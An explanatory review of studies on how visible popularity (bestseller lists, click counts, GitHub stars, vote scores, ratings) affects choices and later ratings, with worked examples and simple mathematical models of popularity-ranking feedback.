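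Most of the omitted books belonged near the bottom of the list. Sorensen compared 75 books that should have appeared at number 13, 14 or 15 with 44 that entered the list at those positions. A novel's sales normally fall from week to week, and about three-quarters of the titles in the data sold best in one of their first four weeks. Sales of the omitted books fell by an average of 22.7% in the week they should have appeared, compared with 7.6% for the listed books. The difference implies that being listed raised sales by about 19% that week.

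That estimate is imprecise (one-tailed p = 0.084). The changes in the listed books' sales had a standard deviation of 70 percentage points. Sales cannot fall by more than 100%, so a spread this wide means that a few books had very large jumps, which may account for much of the difference.

Sorensen's second method used 799 novels and followed each one over time:

sales this week = λ × sales last week + an unexplained change.

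Here λ is the share of a book's sales that carries over from one week to the next. The model gives each book its own usual λ and estimates how much λ rises when the book is on the list. The printed list reflected sales from three weeks earlier, so a book's first appearance was unlikely to coincide with a separate burst of demand. In that first week, λ rose by 8.7 percentage points. In later weeks on the list it rose by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and dropping off the list made no detectable difference.

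The push therefore lasted about a week, but under the model its benefit lasts longer. A novel that would have kept 70% of its sales keeps 78.7% instead, so it sells 12% more that week. If it then returns to keeping 70% a week, its sales stay 12% higher than they would have been. This persistence follows from the form of the model, and Sorensen did not measure it separately.

Shops discounted and displayed bestsellers for as long as they stayed on the list, so an effect that came from promotion should have lasted just as long. Sorensen concludes that the list raised sales mainly because readers learned something new from it. Differences between authors support this. For the most established authors the effect centred on zero, presumably because everyone expected the next John Grisham novel to be a bestseller. For the eleven debut authors who made the list, λ rose by an average of 35 points.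 A debut novel that would have kept 70% of its sales would instead have grown by 5%, making its sales 50% higher than they would have been. (Sorensen's manuscript puts the gain at 57%, but it calculates the extra copies as a share of first-week sales.) Eleven books are a small sample, but nine of them were in the top quarter of all the estimated effects.

Unlike in the song experiments, a higher place on the list didn't bring a detectably larger gain. The first five places raised λ by about 4 points and the last five by about 7, a difference well within the margin of error. Readers can take in fifteen titles at a glance, and the books at the top were mostly the expected ones. The list also had a weak influence compared with television. When Oprah Winfrey's book club announced its choice, the book's extra sales were about six times its sales the week before.

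Sorensen rarely saw a book's sales take off after it reached the list. At most, they declined more slowly for a while. The 205 bestsellers accounted for 84% of all sales in the data, but effects of this size cannot explain much of that concentration. The list also ranked books by weekly sales, so a book's early sales did not count toward its later rank.

To see whether bestsellers' extra sales came at the expense of other novels, Sorensen looked at 595 books that never made the list. They sold somewhat better in weeks when new bestsellers shared their genre. A new romance on the list may bring romance readers into the shops, where some buy a second book. This evidence is indirect, and publishers avoid releasing a novel at the same time as a blockbuster in the same genre, which would hide some lost sales. In Sorensen's nonfiction data, similar titles did seem to compete.

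### Telling diners what sold best

*Observational Learning* (Cai, Chen and Fang, 2007) reports a randomised experiment in a chain of Szechuan restaurants in Beijing. Observational learning means inferring how good something is from what other people chose. It is hard to measure because a bestseller list also draws attention to the items it names. The menu had about 60 hot dishes, so just being named might increase a dish's sales.

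The researchers used two kinds of plaque to separate the two effects. In five restaurants, randomly chosen tables had a plaque naming the five dishes that had sold best there the week before. In four others, the plaques listed five "sample dishes" in random order, with no mention of popularity. Three of these were the top three sellers, and two were picked at random. The remaining tables in all nine restaurants had no plaque. The experiment ran for eight days in October 2006, and the analysis also used bills from the week before, 12,895 in all.

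At tables without a plaque, a party ordered a given top-five dish about 16% of the time. The popularity plaque raised this by 2.1 percentage points, or about 13%. When the researchers used the earlier week's bills to correct for differences between tables, the increase was 3 points, or about 18%. The published version, Cai, Chen and Fang (2009), reports an increase of 13% to 20%. Naming dishes without calling them popular had no significant effect.

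The popular dishes gained partly at the expense of the others, each of which lost very little. Diners at tables with the popularity plaque also reported enjoying their meal more, while those who saw sample dishes did not, so the information seems to have helped them choose. The effect was somewhat stronger among people who seldom ate there, which makes sense if regulars already know which dishes they like. *The influence of food recommendations* (Bookwala, Gallemore and Gómez-Miñambres, 2022) reports a sharper version of this pattern in another field experiment, where only the "most popular" recommendation significantly raised demand, and only among people from outside the region.

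These experiments measure one turn of the feedback loop. The restaurants did not update the plaques during the eight days, so the results cannot show whether a 13% gain in one week would grow, level off or fade with weekly updates. The chain kept using the popularity plaques afterwards, but the researchers did not report what happened to the rankings.

In *An empirical study of observational learning*, Newberry studied an online music market where buyers could see what others had bought. Learning from these purchases benefited consumers and the producers of high-quality music. Buyers had less reason to try unfamiliar music under the industry's usual fixed price than under prices that depended on demand, so they learned less.

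### Popular vendors in small towns

In *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, Tucker and Zhang (2011) studied a New England wedding website that had always listed vendors alphabetically. For two months in 2006, the site sorted 69 bridal shops by the number of clicks they had received and showed the counts. It sorted 47 caterers by clicks but hid the counts, and left 51 florists in alphabetical order without counts. The Music Lab had no group like the caterers, whose list was sorted by popularity but showed no counts.

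Tucker and Zhang compared each vendor's clicks with its clicks in the previous two months. They also separated out vendors in towns of fewer than 50,000 people and treated them as niche businesses, because fewer couples live nearby. The table shows how many extra clicks a bridal shop gained over the two months for each standard deviation of earlier popularity.

| Comparison group | All bridal shops | Small towns | Larger towns |
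|---|---|---|---|
| Florists (alphabetical, counts hidden) | 31 | 67 | 23 |
| Caterers (sorted, counts hidden) | 15 | 61 | 9 |

The average bridal shop received 338 clicks in the two months before the change, so 31 extra clicks are a gain of about 9%. The comparison with florists measures the combined effect of sorting and counts, while the comparison with caterers should measure the effect of the counts alone. If so, roughly half of the advantage came from the position of popular shops on the page, although the estimate of 15 is significant only at the 10% level.

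Popular shops gained overall, and popular shops in small towns gained most. Tucker and Zhang attribute this to how people interpret click counts. Suppose 50 of every 100 couples live near enough to shop A to consider it, only 10 live near enough to shop B, and each shop gets 5 clicks. Shop A has attracted a tenth of its possible customers and shop B half. A visitor who knows where the shops are can reasonably infer that B is better.

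Total clicks on small-town bridal shops rose, while clicks on those in larger towns fell. Caterers showed the opposite pattern, so the displayed numbers seem to have helped niche businesses more than sorting did. Niche sellers therefore have a reason to welcome visible counts if they are popular within their niche, but a little-known shop in a small town doesn't gain from publishing a small number.

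The site assigned the three formats at random, but to whole categories, and each format had only one category. If interest in bridal shops changed for some other reason that summer, that change could look like an effect of the list. Tucker and Zhang found no significant difference in the categories' trends beforehand, and the advantage for popular small-town shops also appeared, though more weakly, when they compared only the week before the format change with the week after. The site recorded clicks, which require much less commitment from a couple than bookings do.

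### Bought stars and inflated download counts

People seem likely to follow the crowd when choosing software, because checking a program properly takes time and skill. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* looked for cascades, in which people follow earlier choices even when their own information favors a different one. It found that downloads jumped or dropped when a product's place in the download ranking changed, and that user reviews had no effect on adoption of the most popular product. But these changes happened in an ordinary market, where something that made people want a product could have raised both its ranking and its later downloads.

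Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, created false popularity and found no effect. Their first experiment used 622 new Python packages on GitHub, a site where developers share code and mark projects they like with a star. The researchers asked people they knew to star 100 randomly chosen packages, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 of these. The packages without bought stars had a median of 19 more stars than the control group, and those with bought stars had a median of 69 more. Median downloads did not differ significantly after one month or at any of the four later checks.

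In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and another 19,102 packages served as controls. The treated packages soon had a median of 83 more downloads than the controls, fewer than the 100 the script had added. After the script stopped, the gap stayed roughly constant. If anything, the treated packages gained slightly fewer new downloads per day.

Shen and Sood suggest two explanations. Developers have strong reasons to check quality, since a bad package can break their own software, and many know that stars are for sale. The second explanation makes the result hard to apply elsewhere, because a count should have less influence on people who distrust it.

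The experiments also did not test a popularity ranking. Shen and Sood kept the number of stars small enough that no package reached GitHub's trending page, so the stars brought almost no extra exposure. The added downloads went into a public log that someone choosing a package might never look at. Average downloads varied so much that the second experiment could not rule out an increase of up to 73% of the mean, although the result for the typical package was much more precise. The finding fits van de Rijt's view that false popularity does lasting harm mainly when it limits what people can find.

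*Culling the Herd* (2016) describes a randomised experiment on a video-on-demand service that artificially moved films up or down a list ranked by viewers' likes. The films returned fairly quickly to the places their quality seemed to merit, more completely than most songs did after Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts. One explanation in the paper is that viewers already knew something about the films from outside the service. Music Lab visitors had no such knowledge of the songs.

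Most fake stars on GitHub promoted disguised malware, according to research that Shen and Sood cite. Such a campaign can succeed without detectably changing average downloads, since one company installing a malicious package may be enough. Real campaigns can also add stars for months, while the experiments gave each package a single boost. Shen and Sood recommend that GitHub show how quickly a project gained its stars and how old the accounts behind them are, because sudden bursts from new accounts are a common sign of fraud. All the stars Shen and Sood bought came from accounts created within a few weeks of the purchase.

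People have tried similar schemes on book charts. Sorensen wrote in 2006 that some authors had bought many copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list, but that none had truly succeeded. Buying a place on a national list means paying for a lot of hardcovers, while a star costs almost nothing.

Shen and Sood point out that coding agents built on language models now choose and install packages with little human oversight, and that star counts could sway these agents more or less than they sway developers. They ran their experiments in 2023 and did not test this.

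### Many searches, many rankings

Search engines also rank partly by popularity. PageRank, the method behind Google's early success, estimates how often someone following links at random would arrive at a page. That frequency is roughly proportional to the number of links pointing to the page. By the early 2000s, critics feared "googlearchy", the result of a feedback loop in which a high rank brought a page more visitors and therefore more links.

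Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, first calculated what such a loop would predict. If people only followed links, a page's traffic t would be proportional to its number of links, k. Now suppose everyone uses a search engine with a single ranking of the whole web. Data from a large crawl showed that a page's rank number falls roughly as k^1.1, and records of seven million searches showed that clicks fall with rank r as 1/r^1.6. Putting these together gives

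t ∝ k^(1.1 × 1.6) ≈ k^1.8.

A site with ten times as many links as another would then get about 63 times the traffic, compared with ten times if people only followed links. The researchers checked this prediction against 28,164 websites, using link counts from Yahoo and traffic estimates from Alexa's browser toolbar. Over much of the range, traffic grew only as about k^0.8, where k is the number of links, so ten times the links brought about six times the traffic, less than either calculation had predicted.

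The reason, according to Fortunato and colleagues, is that nobody sees the single ranking. A search returns only the pages that match it, and most searches match a very small part of the web. In a single list of everything, the top page would get about 63,000 times as many clicks as the page ranked 1,000th. But if a search matches that lower-ranked page and a random one in a hundred of the others, about ten of the 999 pages above it will match too, so it will appear around eleventh. If the top page also matches, it still comes first, but it gets only about 46 times as many clicks. In a narrower search, the lower-ranked page may well come first.

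When the researchers put the actual spread of search sizes into their model, it closely reproduced the traffic data. This makes their explanation plausible without ruling out others, and they mention that people may prefer to link to pages that search engines do not already put at the top. The data come from one period, so they show how unequal traffic was but not whether the same sites kept their lead.

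Later evidence suggests that popularity bias depends on the type of service. In *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure*, Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues (2018) analysed a very large set of web traffic and found that search led people to diverse sources, while social media traffic was concentrated on popular sites. For news, popularity bias was higher overall and differed less between services.

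A site with one chart for everyone is like a search engine that gives the same results for every query. Splitting the chart by category should weaken entrenchment because, as Fortunato and colleagues argue, an item then competes only with others of its kind. A shop with 10,000 books and a single top ten shows ten of them in its chart. If it divides the books equally into 100 categories, each with its own top ten, its charts can show 1,000. Visitors also learn from the categories what to compare a count with, the kind of knowledge that helped the popular small-town bridal shops.

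None of these studies compared one chart with many. The analogy with search is also limited, because people who search have to state what they want, while visitors to a shop may never look beyond the overall chart on the front page. Each category chart can also entrench its own leader, and a chart based on fewer sales is easier to distort. In a category where the leading book sells 20 copies a week, a lucky week or 21 purchases by an author's friends can change which book ranks first.

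## How visible popularity changes the ratings that follow

When a book reaches a chart, people who would otherwise have missed it buy it, and some of them rate it. Visible popularity can therefore change how many people rate an item, who those people are, and the ratings they give. The average rating depends on who rates the item and how they rate it, so it can fall while the number of ratings rises.

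Suppose keen crime readers would give a crime novel 4.6 stars on average and other readers would give it 3.4. Of its first 100 raters, 90 are crime readers, so its average is 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 3.4 = 4.48. The novel then gets onto a bestseller list. By the time it has 1,000 ratings, only 400 come from crime readers, and its average is 0.4 × 4.6 + 0.6 × 3.4 = 3.88. The average has dropped by 0.6 stars because crime readers make up a smaller share of the raters, even though nobody has changed their mind.

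A rival novel gets 4.3 stars from crime readers and 3.1 from others, so both groups like it less than the first novel. But 95 of its 100 raters are crime readers, so its average is 4.24. Sorting by average therefore ranks it above the first novel, although sorting by rating count ranks it below. Suppose the bestseller list also makes every later reader more generous, so that the first novel's average is 4.08 instead of 3.88. Someone who saw only the fall from 4.48 to 4.08 might wrongly conclude that popularity had made readers harsher.

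### One extra vote on a news comment

To learn whether visible opinions change the ratings people give, researchers have to show the same item with different opinions attached. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, did this with 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The researchers could not name the site for legal reasons, but it works much like Reddit, according to MIT News. Over five months, they gave some randomly chosen comments an artificial up-vote and others an artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone. Readers saw each comment's score, its up-votes minus its down-votes.

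| Artificial vote | Chance that the next viewer votes up | Chance that the next viewer votes down | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 32% higher | No change | 25% higher |
| Down | Higher | Higher | No detectable change |

All comparisons are with comments that the researchers left alone. After an artificial down-vote, some readers also voted down, but enough others voted up to cancel the effect. Readers don't seem to have corrected artificial up-votes in the same way. In *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014), Aral adds that up-voted comments were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10. The average score on the site was 1.9, so a 25% increase is only about half a point for a typical comment, but a single early vote could help make a comment one of the most popular on the site. Taylor (2013) describes this as path dependence, meaning that the final score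 depends on which votes came first.

The researchers manipulated a displayed score, not a rating count or a rank. A down-vote lowers this score by one, although it would raise a count of ratings by one. The score also depends on turnout as well as opinion. If 60% of voters vote up and 40% vote down, ten voters add 2 points and twenty add 4, so a score can double just because more people vote. Muchnik and colleagues attribute their result to a mixture of changed opinions and higher turnout, on a site where people tended to vote up anyway. The 25% figure therefore doesn't isolate how far anyone's judgement moved.

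The effect also varied by topic and by whether the reader counted the commenter as a friend or an enemy. Readers followed the artificial up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

Players on Steam, an online shop for computer games, show the opposite asymmetry. Di Lizia (2024), in *Social Influence in Online Reviews*, found that they were more negative when they saw a lower average rating, but that a higher one made no difference. In 2019 Steam introduced a new review system that made earlier ratings less visible to reviewers. Before the change, a 10% higher average rating was associated with a 5.4% higher chance of a positive review, compared with 2.8% afterwards. Good games get good reviews whether or not reviewers look at the average, so this drop is better evidence of influence than the association itself.

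The two results are hard to reconcile. Readers may see a down-vote on a new comment as one person's spite and want to correct it, while a low average on Steam combines the opinions of many people who played the game. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differ in method and in what people were judging. It seems unsafe to assume that either asymmetry would appear on another site.

Whether a distorted average rating corrects itself may depend on which raters it influences most. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, note that the few earlier studies suggested that averages would correct themselves given enough users. Their model assumes that each person's rating falls between their private opinion and the displayed average, but that some people move further towards the average than others. For example, suppose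 half of an item's raters privately think it deserves 5 stars and half think it deserves 2, so the true average is 3.5. If everyone moves halfway towards the displayed average, it still settles at 3.5. If only those who think the item deserves 2 stars do so, the average settles at 4 however many people rate it, because they post 3 stars (halfway between 2 and 4) while the others post 5.

### Prizewinning books and their new readers

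In *The Paradox of Publicity*, Kovács and Sharkey (2014) compared 32 books that had won major awards, such as the Booker Prize, with 32 that had been shortlisted but lost. They used thousands of reviews from Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. The winners attracted more readers soon after the announcement, but their average ratings fell by about a quarter of a star over two years, while the losers' ratings stayed fairly steady.

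To check whether the audience had changed, Kovács and Sharkey predicted how each reader would rate the book from that reader's earlier ratings of other books in the genre. The predicted ratings for winners and losers were equal before the announcement, but lower for winners afterwards. The predictions used nothing the readers had written about the prizewinner, so the drop reflects a change in who was reading it. The new readers included more people who did not usually like that kind of book, as in the crime novel example.

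Kovács and Sharkey also suspect a backlash, in which some readers enjoy a book less once it becomes popular. Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review (2014) that the negative effect of winning disappeared when they controlled for both the change in readers' tastes and the rise in popularity. This fits their explanation but does not show how much of the fall in ratings came from each cause. The prize produced both changes at once, and another effect of winning, such as higher expectations, could have grown along with them.

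In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Rossi and Schleef used MovieLens ratings from 1995 to 2019 to study whether Oscar nominations lower a film's later ratings. A nomination could do this by attracting people with different tastes or by making people with the same tastes expect too much. To separate the two effects, they trained a recommender on ratings from before the nominations and used it to find users with similar preferences. They compared users who rated a film before its nomination with similar users who rated it afterwards. The later group gave lower ratings, and the difference was largest among people who had rated few films.

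This disappointment effect is small. Films that were later nominated had higher ratings than other films before the nominations, and the effect is a little over 7% of that gap. In an earlier draft, Rossi (2021) put the gap at about 0.7 stars, which would make the effect roughly 0.05 stars. *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (HEC Paris, 2026) gives a larger figure of 0.144 stars for the effect of a nomination. But that figure is the difference between the 427 nominated films' average ratings before (3.841) and after (3.697), so it includes any change in who was rating them.

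The growth in the number of ratings also needs careful interpretation. In Rossi's draft, the average nominated film had 360 ratings before its nomination and 5,448 after it, but the later period lasted for years. Nominated films received about 29 ratings each in the ten days before the nominations and about 28 in the ten days after. A nomination may well bring a film a larger audience in the long run, but MovieLens users did not immediately rate the nominees more often. Some users who rated a film after its nomination had probably watched it earlier.

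Prizes and nominations are experts' judgements, whereas a rating count shows how many other customers have rated an item, so the two may raise expectations differently. The change in audience should carry over to popularity rankings more easily, because a bestseller list, like a prize, reaches people who were not looking for that kind of book.

*Culling the Herd* reports a 24-week experiment in which a video-on-demand service randomly changed the number of likes it displayed for each film and the film's place in the menu. Moving a film up one place raised its weekly sales by about 4%. But promoted films got 15.9% fewer sales and 33.1% fewer likes than films that had reached the same place naturally. That works out to about 20% fewer likes per sale, so the promotion seems to have brought in people who were less pleased with what they rented. Demoted films got 27.7% more sales and 30.1% more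 likes than films that were in those places naturally, which is almost the same number of likes per sale.

These ratios are rough, because only premium subscribers, about one in six of the households that could use the service, could like a film. They also don't distinguish a poor match from a poor film. Each place moved had an 84% smaller effect on well-known films, the quarter with the most votes on the film site IMDb, than on the others.

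### When early ratings shape the later audience

An average can also be wrong when all the raters are honest, have similar tastes and don't copy each other. *How Endogenous Crowd Formation Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 80 million online ratings and found that items with higher averages attract more new ratings. Its simulations show that this makes averages too low overall, especially for items with few ratings.

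Suppose two restaurants both deserve 4 stars, but by chance one gets 5 from its first visitor and the other gets 3. The restaurant with 5 stars attracts nine more raters, whose ratings average 4, so its average falls to (5 + 9 × 4) / 10 = 4.1. The restaurant with 3 stars attracts only one more rater, who gives it 4, so its average rises to 3.5. The first restaurant is now overrated by 0.1 stars, while the second is underrated by 0.5. The mean of the two restaurants' averages is 3.8, although the twelve ratings together average 4. If each restaurant had attracted five more raters whose ratings averaged 4, the restaurants' averages would have been about 4.17 and 3.83, and the errors would have cancelled.

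How this affects popularity ranking depends on what the site counts. If it ranks items by their number of positive ratings, an unlucky dislike reduces an item's exposure, so the item gets fewer of the later ratings that would have corrected the mistake. If it ranks them by their total number of ratings, an unlucky start should not push the item down, but the bias can still appear if visitors see the averages and avoid items with low ones.

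Differences in taste add another difficulty. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, had people either take a guaranteed payment or choose one of two pop-culture quizzes that paid according to performance. In the first version, the same quiz was easier for everyone. In the second, one quiz suited people under 30 and the other suited people over 50. Each version had 14 separate markets of 15 younger and 15 older people, who arrived one at a time and saw each quiz's average rating and number of ratings.

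Ratings raised people's earnings when the same quiz was better for everyone. When different quizzes suited younger and older people, ratings did not change average earnings, but the age group suited to the higher-rated quiz earned more relative to the other group. Which quiz was rated higher depended on who had arrived early. If several younger people came first and gave high ratings to the quiz that suited them, older people were drawn to it even though it didn't suit them.

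On ordinary sites, whether people rate something depends partly on what they think of it, but 97% of these participants rated the quiz they took, and the number of earlier ratings did not affect whether they did. Their ratings also closely followed how much they had earned. The problem came from combining honest ratings from two age groups that needed different advice. Showing each group only its own ratings raised earnings.

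Bohren and colleagues also tried hiding a quiz's ratings until it had at least five, as some sites do to protect new items from a few unrepresentative opinions. Early arrivals' tastes then no longer decided which quiz did well, but the results varied between markets as much as before. The quiz that reached five ratings first now had the advantage, whether those ratings were high or low.

### When a large count should reassure

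Shoppers often see an average rating with the number of reviews beside it. Powell, Yu and colleagues (2017) tested how people combine the two by asking them to choose between pairs of invented products, such as phone cases. *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (Heck, Seiling and Bröder, 2020) gives an example in which one case has 3.1 stars from 150 reviews and the other has 3.4 stars from 25. Phone cases on the shopping site averaged about 3.7 stars, so both look worse than usual, and the larger number of reviews only makes it more certain that the first is bad. Yet in pairs where the product with fewer reviews was the better choice according to a statistical model, people chose the one with more reviews 65.5% of the time.

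The damped average, the usual fix for items with few ratings, also shows how much difference the number of reviews should make. With n reviews averaging r, and an average of m for that kind of product, it estimates quality as

(n × r + k × m) / (n + k).

In the model Bohren and colleagues use, the constant k is the variance of individual ratings of one product divided by the variance of true quality between products. The more reviewers disagree about the same product, the more reviews it takes to outweigh the category average. The table uses m = 3.7 and an invented value of 10 for k.

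| Displayed average | Estimate with 2 reviews | With 25 reviews | With 150 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 3.80 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| 3.7 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| 3.1 | 3.60 | 3.27 | 3.14 |

A larger number of reviews should reassure a shopper when the average rating is better than usual and worry them when it is worse. Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen reviews. At an average of 4.3 stars, going from 2 reviews to 25 raises the estimate by 0.33, and adding another 125 raises it by only 0.13. Of the two phone cases, the one with 150 reviews has an estimate of 3.14 and the one with 25 has an estimate of 3.49.

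Heck and colleagues repeated the test with 244 people and a wider range of averages. When two products had the same average, whether high or low, more than 80% of people preferred the one with about 150 reviews to the one with about 25, although the two were nearly equal choices under the statistical model. When the averages differed by at most 0.3 stars and the product with fewer reviews was the better choice under the model, people chose the other one 70.5% of the time, much as in the original studies. That figure fell to 38.5% when the researchers included differences of up to 1.8 stars. People do notice the average, and a large number of reviews influences them most when the averages are close.

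The formula treats every review as an independent opinion from someone whose tastes resemble the shopper's. If later reviewers followed the displayed average, as reviewers on Steam seem to have done, 150 reviews contain less information than 150 independent ones would. If most reviewers wanted something different from the product than the shopper does, even a precise average can mislead. A product may also have many reviews just because it is old or the site displayed it prominently.

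Heck and colleagues point out that following a count can be sensible when other buyers know more than you do, so "bias" may be the wrong word in some cases. Someone buying specialist equipment for the first time, for example, might reasonably be reassured that it has sold well to professionals. The phone-case experiments, however, gave people no reason to think that earlier buyers knew anything beyond what the ratings already showed.

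Powell and colleagues examined 15 million Amazon reviews of more than 350,000 products and found no relationship between a product's number of reviews and its average rating. Powell told Stanford News (2017) that better products might still become more popular. Given the effects in this section, both could be true. Better products may attract more buyers, while the wider audience lowers their average ratings, and the two effects could cancel out.

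### Where the evidence on counts is thin

In the phone-case experiments, people said which product they preferred, but nobody bought or used one. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) tested choices with more at stake by giving students, mostly in Italy, enough money to buy two songs from a set of ten American hits from 1968 that almost none of them knew. One group saw only the songs, in random positions on the screen. Others saw the same layout with either the number of times the first group had downloaded each song or stars based on those numbers.

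Showing the downloads or the stars had essentially no effect on which songs people bought, although it made them listen to more songs. Participants spent almost 17 minutes on average in the experiment, so they had little need to rely on other people's choices. The experiment also offered only ten songs, far fewer than most shops do. The result makes it doubtful that a count sways people who can easily judge for themselves, but it doesn't show whether a count sways people who can't.

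The evidence is thinner still on how a rating count affects the rating people give after trying an item. In the reversed song market, average star ratings hardly differed, but the counts and positions changed together and people chose which songs to hear. On the video service, the number of likes changed along with the film's position. Bohren and colleagues showed the count and the average together, and Di Lizia studied the average. The closest test is probably Hogg and Lerman's with science stories, but their participants judged importance and also chose which stories to open. A cleaner test would assign people items at random, show each item with a randomly chosen number of ratings and no average, and ask how much they enjoyed it.

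## When sorting by popularity helps or harms quality: two mathematical models

Mathematical models let researchers set each item's quality in advance and simulate the market thousands of times, whereas in experiments with songs or quizzes they can only estimate quality and can repeat the market only a few times. The drawback of the models is that researchers must also make up the rules that simulated users follow.

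### Unequal shares from equal items

The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory, starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the colours represent two equally good products and each added ball represents a purchase, every purchase makes that product more likely to sell next.

The chance that the first two added balls are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The pattern continues, so after 100 draws every number of added red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The red share eventually settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2015) similarly proves that the market shares of two products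 with equal quality and visibility settle at random values.

Luck matters less if the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 50 of each colour, the final share of red balls is between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases.

In a popularity ranking, an item's advantage depends on its place, not its exact count, so a lead of one purchase gives the same advantage as a lead of a thousand. As in the earlier example of the two textbooks, the order eventually becomes permanent, and chance can decide which order that is. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, show that an order can last only if, under that order, each item gains faster on average than the items below it. A ranked urn has a limited number of possible final splits, which can be found by checking each order, whereas the ordinary urn can end at any split.

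### Choosing by rank or by quality

In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) add differences in quality. Each item has a quality q between 0 and 1, which determines how often people pick it when they cannot see its popularity. (The Music Lab researchers called this appeal.) Users arrive one at a time and pick one item each. With probability β, a user goes by popularity and picks the item at rank r with a probability proportional to r^(−α). Otherwise the user goes by quality and picks an item with a probability proportional to q. The chance of picking item i is therefore

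(1 − β) × qᵢ / (sum of all q) + β × rᵢ^(−α) / (sum of all r^(−α)).

The item's count then rises by one, and the ranking is updated for the next user. β is how often people rely on popularity, and α is how sharply their attention falls with rank. Rank makes no difference when α is 0. If α is 1, the second item gets half as many popularity picks as the first, and the third gets a third as many as the first. In the search-engine data that Fortunato and colleagues analysed, clicks fell with an α of about 1.6.

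In an example with α = 1, three items have qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The worst item happens to rank first and the best second. The qualities add up to 1.5, and the rank weights to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.833.

| Item | Quality | Share of quality picks | Place | Share of popularity picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.9 | 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.600 | 2nd | 0.5 / 1.833 = 0.273 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.333 | 3rd | 0.333 / 1.833 = 0.182 |
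| Worst | 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.5 = 0.067 | 1st | 1 / 1.833 = 0.545 |

If β is 0.4, the average gains per choice are

best: 0.6 × 0.600 + 0.4 × 0.273 = 0.47

worst: 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.4 × 0.545 = 0.26

so the best item catches up. If β is 0.9, they are

best: 0.1 × 0.600 + 0.9 × 0.273 = 0.31

worst: 0.1 × 0.067 + 0.9 × 0.545 = 0.50

and the worst item pulls further ahead. The switch comes where the best item's advantage in quality picks equals the worst item's advantage in popularity picks:

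(1 − β) × (0.600 − 0.067) = β × (0.545 − 0.273), which gives β ≈ 0.66.

The same check on all six possible orders shows which ones can last. When β is below about 0.49, only the correct order can last, so the ranking eventually settles into it whatever happens at the start. Between 0.49 and 0.66, the middle item can stay in first place permanently, but the worst item cannot. Above 0.66, the worst item can too, and at 0.9 any of the six orders can last.

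With only the example's three items, popularity never raises the average quality of what people pick at this α. Even when the items are in the correct order, popularity picks have an average quality of 0.65, compared with 0.71 for quality picks, because 18% of popularity picks go to the worst item. But in a catalogue of 1,000 items with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, quality picks average 0.67, while popularity picks would average about 0.87 if the items were in the correct order. Popularity can then help users by concentrating their choices on items that earlier users picked for their quality.

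Nematzadeh and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a million choices for each combination of α and β. Average quality was highest with α at 1 and β at about 0.4. In the published version of the paper, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) used 1,000 items and 100 million choices per simulation, and the best β near α = 1 was about 0.3. Popularity helped only in a narrow range, since any reliance on it lowered average quality when α was below 1 and also at α = 3, though the results at α = 3 were noisier.

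A higher α does harm because the ranking settles too early. The top item in a long list gets about 61% of popularity picks when α is 2, compared with 13% among 1,000 items when α is 1. An item that is lucky at the start gets most of these picks before the quality picks have shown which items are better. In the simulations with β at 0.6, average quality soon stopped improving when α was 2 but kept rising when α was 1, and results varied more from run to run at the higher α. When α is 0, popularity picks are completely random, so they only add noise.

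Even near the best setting, mistakes at the very top are hard to correct. With 1,000 items again, α at 1 and β at 0.3, first place brings an item 0.020 more picks per choice than second place. Quality picks are spread over so many items that a perfect item gets only 0.0014 more of them per choice than a worthless one. Once the top two items' counts are well apart, no difference in quality can reverse their order. Around 30th place, neighbouring positions bring almost the same number of picks, so an item has to be only about 0.03 better than the one above to catch up with it. Average quality can therefore be high even if luck decides the order of the first few items.

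Ciampaglia and colleagues also measured how well the popularity order matched the quality order. The match was perfect when nobody relied on popularity, slightly worse at moderate values of β, and no better than chance when everyone did.

### Comparing a few items

Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, assume that every user judges the quality of K different items and picks the best. The system draws these items one after another, with probabilities proportional to r^(−α), where r is an item's popularity rank, so popular items are more likely to be included. Users never misjudge the items they inspect, but they know nothing about the rest. The researchers ask how large K must be to guarantee that the popularity order eventually matches the quality order exactly.

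If α is 0, users pick the best of 100 items in 2.00% of visits and the second-best in 1.98%. A better item is always slightly more likely to be picked, so the correct order emerges in the long run. However, users don't get especially good items, because on average they pick one that ranks about 67th, counting up from the worst.

When users mildly prefer popular items (α above 0 and at most 1), the necessary K grows without limit as the catalogue grows. For 100 films and an α of about 0.5, users would have to compare at least nine.

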